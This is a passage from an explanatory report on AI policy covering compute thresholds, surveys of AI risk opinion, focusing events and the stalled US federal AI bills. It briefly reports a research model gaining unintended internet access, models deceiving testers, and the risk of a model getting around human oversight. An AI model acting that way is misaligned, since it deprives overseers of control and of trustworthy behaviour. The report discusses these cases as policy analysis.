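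If a developer uses 100,000 chips and each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a plausible figure for Nvidia's H100, they reach 10²⁵ operations in about three days and 10²⁶ in about 29 days. The largest data centre that Epoch AI knows of has the capacity of 1.5 million such chips. At the same efficiency, it could reach 10²⁶ in about two days.

A developer can do this calculation before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model's abilities. Thresholds therefore let governments step in early, which is one reason *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* supports them. Thresholds also exempt most small companies and universities.

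But the amount of compute used to train a model doesn't show whether it is safe. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that governments should use training compute to pick out models for closer scrutiny, not to decide whether a risk is acceptable. A large model may turn out to be harmless, and the law should let its developer show this. The EU's rule fits that advice reasonably well, because the Act only presumes that a model above 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities".

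### Should the threshold go up or down?

A fixed compute threshold covers more models as training runs grow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first known model above 10²⁶ FLOP. It projects about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, with the 2030 figure ranging from 61 in its cautious scenario to 528 in its aggressive one. Regulators would have to examine all these models or raise the threshold, and an evaluation unit of 36 people could not study hundreds of models closely.

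Rising training efficiency is a reason to lower the compute threshold in a law. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a developer can train a catastrophically dangerous model with less compute than the threshold, the law won't cover it. Eventually such a model might need so little compute that someone could train it on a small cluster that no government monitors. If a single consumer graphics chip were enough, regulating compute would probably be unworkable.

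These recommendations conflict because the threshold serves a different purpose in each. To cover only the newest and largest models, a government has to keep raising it. If 10²⁵ was right for that purpose in 2023, fivefold annual growth makes the equivalent 1.25 × 10²⁷ three years later. If the government instead wants to cover every model above a fixed level of danger, it has to keep lowering the threshold, and a tenfold efficiency gain each year brings 10²⁵ down to 10²² over the same period. The two results differ by a factor of 125,000, and no threshold between them serves both purposes well.

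The case for following the largest models is that new dangers will probably appear there first. Suppose a dangerous ability first emerges in a model trained with 10²⁷ operations. At Ho's best guess, developers could reproduce it with 10²⁶ operations a year later, though his range runs from about seven months to more than three years. A threshold that follows the largest models can therefore give a government some time to study a danger and prepare for its spread, but it cannot contain the danger permanently.

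Developers can also deliberately avoid a threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training. A company could also start from someone else's model or distil a stronger one, which means training a new model to imitate it. Ho describes an early case in which a distilled language model kept 97% of the original's abilities with about 3% of its training compute. The computer scientist Sara Hooker considers fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Her criticism applies most strongly to a law that relies on a single number and has no good way to revise it.

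### Reasoning at run time

Since 2024 developers have also improved their models by letting them compute for longer when they answer. A reasoning model works through many intermediate steps before it gives a result. Developers can also have a model produce many answers and select the best. Both methods use computing power at run time, called inference compute, which does not count towards the training total. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a finding that on some benchmarks, reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models.

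The largest training run no longer necessarily produces the best model. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it focused on the later stages of training a smaller model. Epoch AI thought this was unlikely to happen again with GPT-6, so training compute is still linked to a model's ability, but less closely than before.

*Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing thresholds and found that none imposes a duty based on run-time compute. In its example, a model that answers in a single pass would need 10²⁶ operations of training to gain a certain ability. With enough reasoning or repeated attempts at run time, a model might need only 10²⁴ for the same ability, which is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's.

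One possible response is to count both training compute and run-time compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a weighted sum of their logarithms, a × log(training compute) + b × log(run-time compute). If a and b are equal, a model with a hundredth of the training compute gets the same score when it uses a hundred times as much compute at run time. The paper calls this measure imperfect, and the measure would be hard to write into law. Somebody has to choose a and b, and the right values probably differ between tasks, since extra reasoning helps more with mathematics than with recalling a fact. A developer also cannot know before release how much run-time compute its customers will use, and it may never find out if it publishes the model's weights.

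Europe's law has some protection against this problem. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains that crossing 10²⁵ operations is only one of several ways for a model to count as posing systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model based on its capabilities. California's frontier law doesn't cover a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, however long the model reasons before it answers, unless the legislature changes the definition.

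## Why does public worry about AI seldom turn into law?

In October 2026, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to an AP-NORC Center poll reported in Bull (2026), *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. That month, about 1% named computers or technology as the country's most important problem, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series. The gap between these figures helps explain why legislators have felt so little pressure to write an AI law. Such a law is also hard to write because AI is difficult to define and hardware keeps changing.

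### What AI researchers think

The most quoted figure comes from a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 researchers who had published at major conferences or in major journals. One question asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A minority of researchers who gave much higher numbers pulled up the mean.

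The social scientists O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) criticise this question in *What are AI researchers worried about?* They object that asking for a probability hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are, and that the survey that asked it came from an organisation focused on existential risk. They analysed survey responses from 4,260 researchers, collected in June and July 2024. Only 3.4% of answers to the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" concerned existential risk. Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). In the same survey, 87% thought AI's benefits at least balanced its risks.

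The 3.4% figure for existential risk depends partly on how the team sorted the answers. The team put alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) in separate categories. Together with existential risk, these add up to at most 12%, since one answer could fall into several categories. That is about the same share as feared malicious use, but still a small minority. Fewer than one in ten of the invited researchers took part, so people with strong views may be overrepresented. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, had already argued in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrated her own method because of misunderstandings.

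The two surveys conflict less than they seem to, because the first measured a belief and the second measured its importance relative to others. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening.

A newer study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), covers a shorter period. In late 2025, 272 experts judged 24 risks over the next five years using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds and can change their answers after reading each other's reasons. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies carried on as they were. AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception and cyberattack, ranked highest at 21.5%. Even with practical precautions in place, the experts put five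 risks above 10%.

That study defined a "catastrophe" as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Hurricane Katrina caused losses that large, so the study's numbers can't be compared with estimates of extinction. The experts' view of who should act is more relevant to law. They considered AI users and the public most vulnerable and held general-purpose AI developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies most responsible, so the people who could reduce the risks are mostly not the ones who would suffer most from them.

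Researchers who agree about a danger may still disagree about the remedy. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 of them counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. The interviewees were split on whether governments should set "red lines" that developers may not cross, but almost all favoured transparency. A legislator who consulted them would find broad support for a disclosure law but for little else.

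### What the public thinks

Different pollsters get similar results when they ask Americans about the speed of AI. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reports a February 2026 survey in which 63% gave that answer, 19% said the pace was about right and 2% wanted it faster. In a Fox News poll a month earlier, 6 in 10 registered voters said the use of AI was moving too quickly.

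Support for rules is even broader. The *AI Polling Memo* (2026) from Public Citizen, which campaigns for regulation, cites a September 2025 Gallup survey in which 97% agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules. In the same survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result, including 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans. The wording encourages agreement, because it combines AI safety with data security, which almost everybody wants, and mentions no drawback except slower development. But even if a tougher question lost a quarter of these supporters, 60% of respondents would still be in favor.

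Many of the same people doubt that the federal government can regulate AI properly. In Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 63% of voters lacked faith in its ability to do so, a share that had barely changed since 2023. A voter who wants rules but expects Congress to botch them has less reason to support a candidate for promising them.

Most people also worry about harms more immediate than loss of control. When O'Donovan and colleagues compared their results with a 2023 survey of the British public, both groups chose the same three harms first: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service. Saad (2026) reports in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that the share of U.S. workers who worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete rose seven points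 in a year to 27%.

### The collective warnings

Since 2023, prominent people have also issued warnings together. In March of that year the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the open letter of 2015, called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not. No laboratory announced a pause in response, and no government imposed one.

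Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and said that reducing it should be "a global priority". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) counts hundreds of prominent people among the signatories. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Unlike the letter of 2015, the statement mentioned extinction, so nobody could sign it while thinking the danger negligible. But it asked for no particular measure, which is probably why so many people who disagreed about policy signed it.

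The Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence, published in October 2025, was much more specific. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported it. Hinton and Bengio signed again, as did Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. This range of signatories shows that the subject had not yet become partisan. None of the heads of the leading AI companies signed. A legislator would still have had to work out what to prohibit, since nobody knows in advance which training run will produce a superintelligence.

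On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 3,800-word essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development, days after an employee had quit over safety concerns. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that he wanted independent auditors to check companies' safety standards, and countries to cooperate on rules. Three other chief executives, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, agreed in social media posts that the pace should slow. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that all this took nine hours. There was no common text to sign, so the four men had endorsed slowing down but no shared plan for doing it.

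The agreement didn't extend to the whole industry. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that some technology leaders bristled at the idea that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. But executives in Europe, including Pip White, who runs Anthropic's business in northern Europe, joined the call for global cooperation on regulation (Forsdick, 2026, *‘Our industry sees the risks and is concerned’*). OpenAI also backed parts of a federal bill that would require independent audits (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

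A company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, so executives who want a slower pace have good reason to want a law that binds every company. In September 2026, executives were publicly asking for something like this. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate than before but expected no quick result. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), by 28 September the only step Congress could plausibly take before the elections was a fairly weak measure on electricity costs.

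### Support and salience

Salience is how important people consider an issue compared with others, which is separate from their opinion on it. Polls on AI rules measure opinion, while Gallup's question about the country's most important problem roughly measures salience. In October 2026, 26% of Americans named the government itself as the top problem and 17% named inflation. Computers and technology, the closest category to AI, was named by 1%.

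That comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. Gallup's respondents answer in their own words, and most think of only one or two problems, so nearly every issue scores low. Gallup also has no separate category for AI, and someone who fears losing a job to it might answer "unemployment". But questions that offer a list give similar results. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, health care and the war with Iran led voters' priorities just before the elections.

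Few senior congressional staffers expected AI to be a top issue for voters. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked them in April which three issues would matter most to voters in November. Inflation and the cost of living appeared in 93% of the answers, and AI or data centres in 6%. Staffers from the two parties barely differed on this.

Suppose 80,000 of a district's 100,000 voters want AI rules, but only 1,000 would change their vote over the subject. A representative who blocks the rules risks losing those 1,000 votes. If opponents of the rules then pay for advertisements about the cost of living that win the representative 2,000 votes, the representative gains more votes than they lose by blocking the rules, even though four in five voters wanted them.

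In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, a 2011 book about the law on corporate takeovers, the political scientist Pepper Culpepper found that organised business usually got its way while the public paid little attention, and that its advantage shrank when an issue became prominent. Low public attention mostly hurts bills that have determined opponents, as bills on frontier AI usually do. Legislatures pass many other laws that hardly any voter could name, on subjects such as bankruptcy procedure or food labels.

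### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

One explanation for the lack of law is that warnings about AI hinder regulation. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports critics' view that a preoccupation with speculative scenarios draws attention away from discrimination, privacy and labour rights, and from regulation in those areas. If the critics are right, warnings about extinction might make a law on biased hiring software slightly less likely.

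Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). They registered their predictions, then ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read headlines about its immediate effects on society or its benefits. Participants then rated how worried they were about various dangers.

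The headlines about AI catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. People were also much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whatever they had read. This is good evidence against the idea that one fear about AI crowds out another.

It is weaker evidence about legislatures, which have a fixed supply of committee time and floor votes. A senator who holds three hearings on superintelligence has less time for hearings on hiring software. Reading a few headlines also only weakly resembles following years of news coverage. Still, the laws that legislatures have passed don't fit the distraction theory well. If talk of extinction had crowded out present harms, there should be more law on extinction than on deepfakes and chatbots, but the opposite is closer to the truth.

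### The elections of November 2026

AI was more prominent in the 2026 midterm elections than in any earlier American campaign. Candidates of both parties talked about job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres, as the law firm WilmerHale described in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. Democrats won both houses of Congress, but AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*. Campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, and groups favouring AI safety did well. Transformer thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign it.

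Voters had a far more direct say on data centres. CNBC counted 41 local measures in 10 states that would restrict their construction, and voters opposed the data centres in nearly all of them, Political Wire reported. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to the news site Capital B. Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

So worry about AI can turn into law quickly, as it did where people could see the harm from the road or on a monthly bill, and where voters could decide the matter without going through a legislature. But the measures restrict buildings, so a company that cannot build in one county can look for another, and a model trained there has the same abilities and flaws.

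This follows an older pattern. Black and Murray (2019) found in *Regulating AI and Machine Learning* that governments tended to regulate a technology early when it used a shared or scarce resource. Britain had a law on powered road vehicles in 1861, two decades before the modern car, because those vehicles shared the road with horses and pedestrians. Countries met in Berlin to agree on rules for radio in 1906, ten years after Marconi's first demonstrations, because stations competed for a limited number of frequencies. The telephone, by contrast, used wires that anyone could add to, and Congress did not regulate it until 1910, 34 years after Bell's patent.

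Data centres fit the first group because they draw on a shared supply of power and water. Self-driving cars, which the states regulated early, also fit. A model that answers questions over the internet resembles the telephone. Black and Murray add that in recent decades safety has replaced scarcity as the main reason for requiring approval in advance, as with medicines. A frontier model could qualify by that standard, but somebody first has to persuade legislators that it is dangerous, which is less obvious than crowding on the roads.

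### Focusing events

Disasters often lead legislators to act. The political scientist Thomas Birkland, who studied such cases in *After Disaster* (1997), defined a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or shows that greater harm is possible, affects a particular place or group of people, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. For example, the oil tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year after more than a decade of deadlock.

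Birkland thought that a focusing event such as a disaster puts a subject on the agenda, but that whether laws follow depends on who is prepared. Earthquakes led to more policy than hurricanes did, and he attributed this to the scientists and engineers who specialised in earthquakes and had proposals ready. Hurricanes had no comparable group.

American drug law is probably the clearest example. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, as a liquid. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze, and the company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. More than 100 people died, many of them children. No law required a safety test. The FDA could seize the bottles only because the label said "elixir", which wrongly implied that the product contained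 alcohol. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no legal ground to act.

Congress had been arguing over a new drug law since 1933. After the deaths, it added a requirement that manufacturers submit evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it, and President Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938. The change from rules that applied after harm to rules that applied before sale came about eight months after the first deaths.

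The second case is thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness. It caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies around the world. Few were American, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, had kept the drug off the US market since 1960 by repeatedly asking the manufacturer for better data. Even though the 1938 law had largely worked, a *Washington Post* report on Kelsey in July 1962 revived a drug bill that Senator Estes Kefauver had been struggling to pass, and it became law that October.

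Kefauver had begun by investigating high drug prices, but the final amendments left out most of his pricing proposals. Their best-known requirement was that manufacturers prove a drug effective, although thalidomide's effectiveness as a sedative had not been in doubt. The amendments did address the thalidomide case in one way, by no longer letting a drug onto the market automatically if the FDA failed to object in time. Legislators in a hurry seem to pass whatever bill is already available, and it may address a different problem from the one in the news.

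### Recombinant DNA, a case without a disaster

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Some feared that they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked colleagues around the world to suspend certain experiments, and researchers largely complied. About 140 people, mostly scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar in California and agreed on precautions that were stricter for potentially more dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, turned these precautions into detailed guidelines in June 1976, although nobody had been hurt.

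The guidelines were only soft law, which weakens this case as an answer to Birkland, though people who want early rules for AI often mention it. A university that ignored the guidelines could lose its grants, but a private company could ignore them without penalty. Congress considered more than a dozen bills that would have bound everyone and passed none. Binding law came mainly from a few localities, such as Cambridge, Massachusetts, whose city council adopted an ordinance in 1977 covering research at Harvard and MIT.

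This method would work poorly for AI, because in 1976 most of the people doing these experiments depended on public grants. The companies that train frontier models use investors' money and their own revenue, so no agency can set conditions by threatening to withdraw a grant. Biologists also paused their own experiments while they asked for rules, whereas the chief executives who asked for a slower pace in September 2026 did so while their companies continued to compete.

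Laws usually follow disasters, but some AI laws are exceptions. The EU added its chapter on general-purpose models, and California and New York passed their laws on frontier developers, without a mass-casualty event to prompt them. In Europe, the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 seems to have had some of the effect of a focusing event, because it was sudden and legislators could immediately try ChatGPT themselves.

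### Deepfakes and companion chatbots

When AI has hurt identifiable people, American legislators have acted much as Birkland would expect. In October 2023 a classmate used an AI program to make fake nude pictures of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Aledo, Texas, and spread them on Snapchat. Some were still online months later, when her mother took the case to Senator Ted Cruz. Cruz and the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar sponsored the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The House passed the act 409 to 2, and President Trump signed it in May 2025.

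Companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, followed a similar course. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October and later spoke in favour of a California bill to regulate such chatbots. Governor Newsom signed it in October 2025, nine months after its introduction. The law requires companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine if they might think otherwise, to remind minors of this at least every three hours, and to have a procedure for dealing with users who mention suicide. Families can sue if a company breaks these rules.

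The European Union moved quickly too. Around the turn of 2026, users had the chatbot Grok undress real women and children in photographs, which caused an international scandal. The EU banned AI "nudification" apps in an amendment to the AI Act that took effect in July, and the European Commission announced in December that the ban had begun to apply. The same amendment postponed duties for high-risk AI systems.

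Each of these cases has a victim and an injury that anyone can understand from a single sentence. The law forbids conduct that almost nobody wants to defend, and legislators did not need a theory about how the technology would develop. Misalignment has none of these advantages. A model that deceives its testers in a laboratory has injured nobody, and it takes some explaining to show why the test matters.

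### Did the incidents of 2026 lead to binding rules?

Several events in 2026 resembled what the warnings describe. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

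In October, researchers at the security startup Cathedral reported that their AI agents had broken into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, and said Cathedral had overstated the risk, according to eSecurity Planet. People had directed the agents, so this was not a loss of control. It was closer to an ordinary break-in carried out very quickly, and existing computer crime law already covers unauthorised access.

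By early December 2026 neither the pauses nor the breach had produced a binding rule. OpenAI's precautions are self-imposed, and the company could drop them without breaking any AI-specific law. The White House obtained promises from six companies to use outside auditors, but these are also voluntary.

The September pause meets much of Birkland's definition, which includes events that only reveal the possibility of greater harm, but it had no victim and no independent account of the facts. In 1937, by contrast, FDA inspectors traced the bottles and counted the dead themselves. The public knows about the research model mainly from the company that built it, which chose when to disclose the incident and could present it as a problem already solved. A duty to report such incidents to a public body would change that, and might give later incidents more political effect.

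It is also too early to conclude that these incidents will have no legal effect, since only a few months have passed. Congress took eight months to act after the first sulfanilamide deaths, even with a bill that was already five years old, and the new Congress does not sit until January 2027. But because a loss of control might be irreversible, the best hope under Birkland's theory is a near miss that is frightening enough to produce a law and small enough to recover from, which nobody can plan.

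### Should warnings that have not come true count for less?

The gap between public worry and law may be reasonable. People hear many warnings, and one sensible way to sort them is to see which come true. OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 for fear of misuse, then released it that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The letter of March 2023 called for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, and companies have since released dozens of them without a catastrophe. On this view, voters rank AI below inflation because inflation is hurting them now, and legislators who follow those priorities are doing their job. O'Donovan and colleagues come close to this view when they urge policymakers to work on risks that already clearly concern people instead of speculating about future ones.

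The argument is right that people whose predictions fail should lose some credibility, but how much depends on what they predicted. Three years without a catastrophe are much stronger evidence against a prediction of immediate disaster than against a prediction of a small yearly risk. Suppose a voter in 2023 thought the warnings were equally likely to be sound or baseless, and took "sound" to mean a 20% chance of catastrophe each year and "baseless" to mean none. After three years without a catastrophe, the voter should lower the probability that the warnings were sound from 50% to 0.8³ / (0.8³ + 1), or about 34%. If "sound" meant a 2% chance each year, the probability would barely change, falling to about 48%.

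Even that calculation assumes the risk was there from the beginning. Most of the gravest warnings concern systems more capable than any that existed in 2023, and the good behaviour of weaker systems is little evidence of how those would behave. By 2026 some smaller parts of the warnings had also come true. For example, a research model had gained internet access its developer didn't intend. By then the experts in Saeri and colleagues' study were giving double-digit odds of catastrophe within five years.

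A better version of the argument is that precautions can do harm if the warning behind them is wrong. The prohibition that the signatories of October 2025 wanted would do great harm in that case, while incident reports and outside tests would do much less. The Asilomar biologists' warning also did not come true, and the precautions that followed slowed some research for a few years. The NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1978, after experiments suggested that the danger was smaller than many had feared.

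## Why has the United States Congress passed no general AI safety law?

Congress can pass AI laws when its members agree, as they did in 2025 on the Take It Down Act against intimate deepfakes. Yet as of early December 2026, no federal statute required developers to test frontier models for dangerous behaviour, report incidents or let outsiders check their work. Most leading developers are American, so a federal law would reach more of them than any other country's law.

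Members of Congress have written many bills on AI safety. They have mostly disagreed about what a federal law should do to the AI laws that states have already passed, and congressional procedure makes it easy for such a disagreement to stop a bill.

### The route a bill has to take

A bill normally starts in committee, and neither chamber has one committee in charge of AI. In the House, Energy and Commerce may review a bill's rules on companies, and Science, Space and Technology may review its rules on testing. A chair can stop a bill by never scheduling a markup, the meeting where members amend it and vote on it. A bill approved in committee still needs floor time, which the Speaker controls in the House and the majority leader controls in the Senate.

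Senators can also keep a debate going indefinitely (a filibuster) unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it. Republicans held 53 seats after the 2024 elections, so even a united party needed seven votes from the other side. Ending a filibuster can also take several days of floor time, so senators pass most uncontroversial bills by unanimous consent. A request for unanimous consent fails if any senator objects (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The bill can still pass after an objection, but the majority leader then has to spend those days on it or move on to something else.

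The main way around the filibuster is budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass tax and spending measures by a simple majority. A requirement to test AI models would probably not qualify, because it has little to do with the budget.

Bills also expire if they have not passed both chambers by the end of a two-year Congress, and they then have to start again. The Congress that debated the bills of 2025 and 2026 ends on 3 January 2027.

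### Nine forums and a roadmap

In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, tried to bypass the committees. With one other Democrat and two Republicans, he held nine closed meetings, called AI Insight Forums, between September and December. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman attended the first, where Schumer asked the guests whether the government needed to play a role in regulating AI. Everyone raised a hand. The question was easy to agree on because a "role" could mean anything from funding research to licensing models.

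The four senators published a roadmap in May 2024 that called for at least $32 billion a year for nonmilitary AI research. It left regulation to the committees that the forums had bypassed.

In July 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have written the AI Safety Institute, a small federal testing body, into law. The institute's tests were voluntary. Even so, MeriTalk reports that Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, called it "radical" and unsuccessfully offered several amendments against President Biden's executive order on AI. Neither chamber voted on the bill before that Congress ended. After Republicans won the Senate, Cruz became the committee's chair in January 2025.

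### The ban on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House passed a large budget bill by one vote. One provision would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws aimed at AI, without replacing them with federal rules. Senator Ted Cruz rewrote it as a condition on federal broadband money so that it could pass through reconciliation without Democratic votes.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried about her state's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from AI copies of their voices. She and Cruz agreed on a shorter ban with exceptions for child safety and for laws like Tennessee's, but she then backed out. According to StateScoop, she said the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", and that Congress should pass its own protections before blocking the states. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from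 GOP bill after complaints from states* quotes Cruz as saying the compromise could have "passed easily" with her support.

On 1 July the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because once the deal had collapsed, supporters had nothing to gain by voting to keep the provision, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. But the episode showed that Republicans could not agree on preemption, meaning a federal law that displaces state laws on the same subject, even when they could pass it without Democratic votes. Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025) describes further safety bills that members introduced in the months after the vote. Supporters of preemption tried again that December, through the annual defence bill, and failed.

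On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones and withhold some broadband money from the states concerned. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the laws stayed in force unless a court decided otherwise. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws. Democrats responded with a bill to repeal the order. Sen. Brian Schatz's office lists ten cosponsors and House sponsors, all Democrats.

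The White House published its legislative framework for AI on 20 March 2026. Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* describes seven priorities and a broader strategy of preempting state laws. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accepted that the bill had to be bipartisan and called this a "big challenge" (Mueller, *White House doubles down on AI bill*, 2026). A week after the launch, Republicans openly disagreed about AI's effects on children and voters, according to Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026).

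### The Great American AI Act

Preemption can also be part of a bargain in which developers get one set of rules for the whole country and people who want more safety get federal duties placed on those developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the 2025 ban, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who favoured more oversight, tried to write such a bargain. They and four colleagues released a 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, on 4 June 2026.

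Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill that would require frontier model developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model they use internally gets around human oversight. A violation could cost up to $1 million a day. The draft would also give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the AI Safety Institute, $100 million a year and the power to license outside auditors. In exchange, for three years states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models.

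There is a good argument for a single national system. A developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so the strictest state can end up making rules for the whole country. States also have fewer specialists than the federal government. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) uses the example of a new Illinois law that requires audits but lets the developer pick and pay the auditor, and gives the state no explicit power to write detailed standards. Auditors will therefore tend to compete to cause developers the least trouble. A federal agency could license auditors, set minimum requirements and revoke the licence of any auditor that approves everything.

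Bullock still concluded that the draft would do more harm than good as written, because its preemption was too broad. Trahan's office named the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois and a few others, but Bullock expects the draft to preempt more than those, because courts would probably consider what a state law does in practice, regardless of its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban was in effect a command to slaughterhouses that federal law barred the state from issuing.

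Suppose a state forbids chatbots to encourage children to harm themselves. The law is written to regulate a product on sale, but if the company can comply only by retraining the model, a court might decide that the law regulates development and cannot be enforced. Bullock thinks a Texas law whose prohibitions include developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material would almost certainly become unenforceable. A legislator who voted for the draft to get frontier audits could therefore have to explain to parents why a child safety law no longer applied.

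Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the current minimum for AI legislation into a federal maximum. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control but opposed the draft. An industry group with about 80 member companies supported the draft, according to Legis1.

The three-year limit only partly addresses Carson's point. Bullock mainly objects that the draft would also block laws that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, as AI becomes more capable and its risks harder to deny. States have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, so the country might have to rely on the rules in place in 2026 for a long time.

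### The FRONTIER Act

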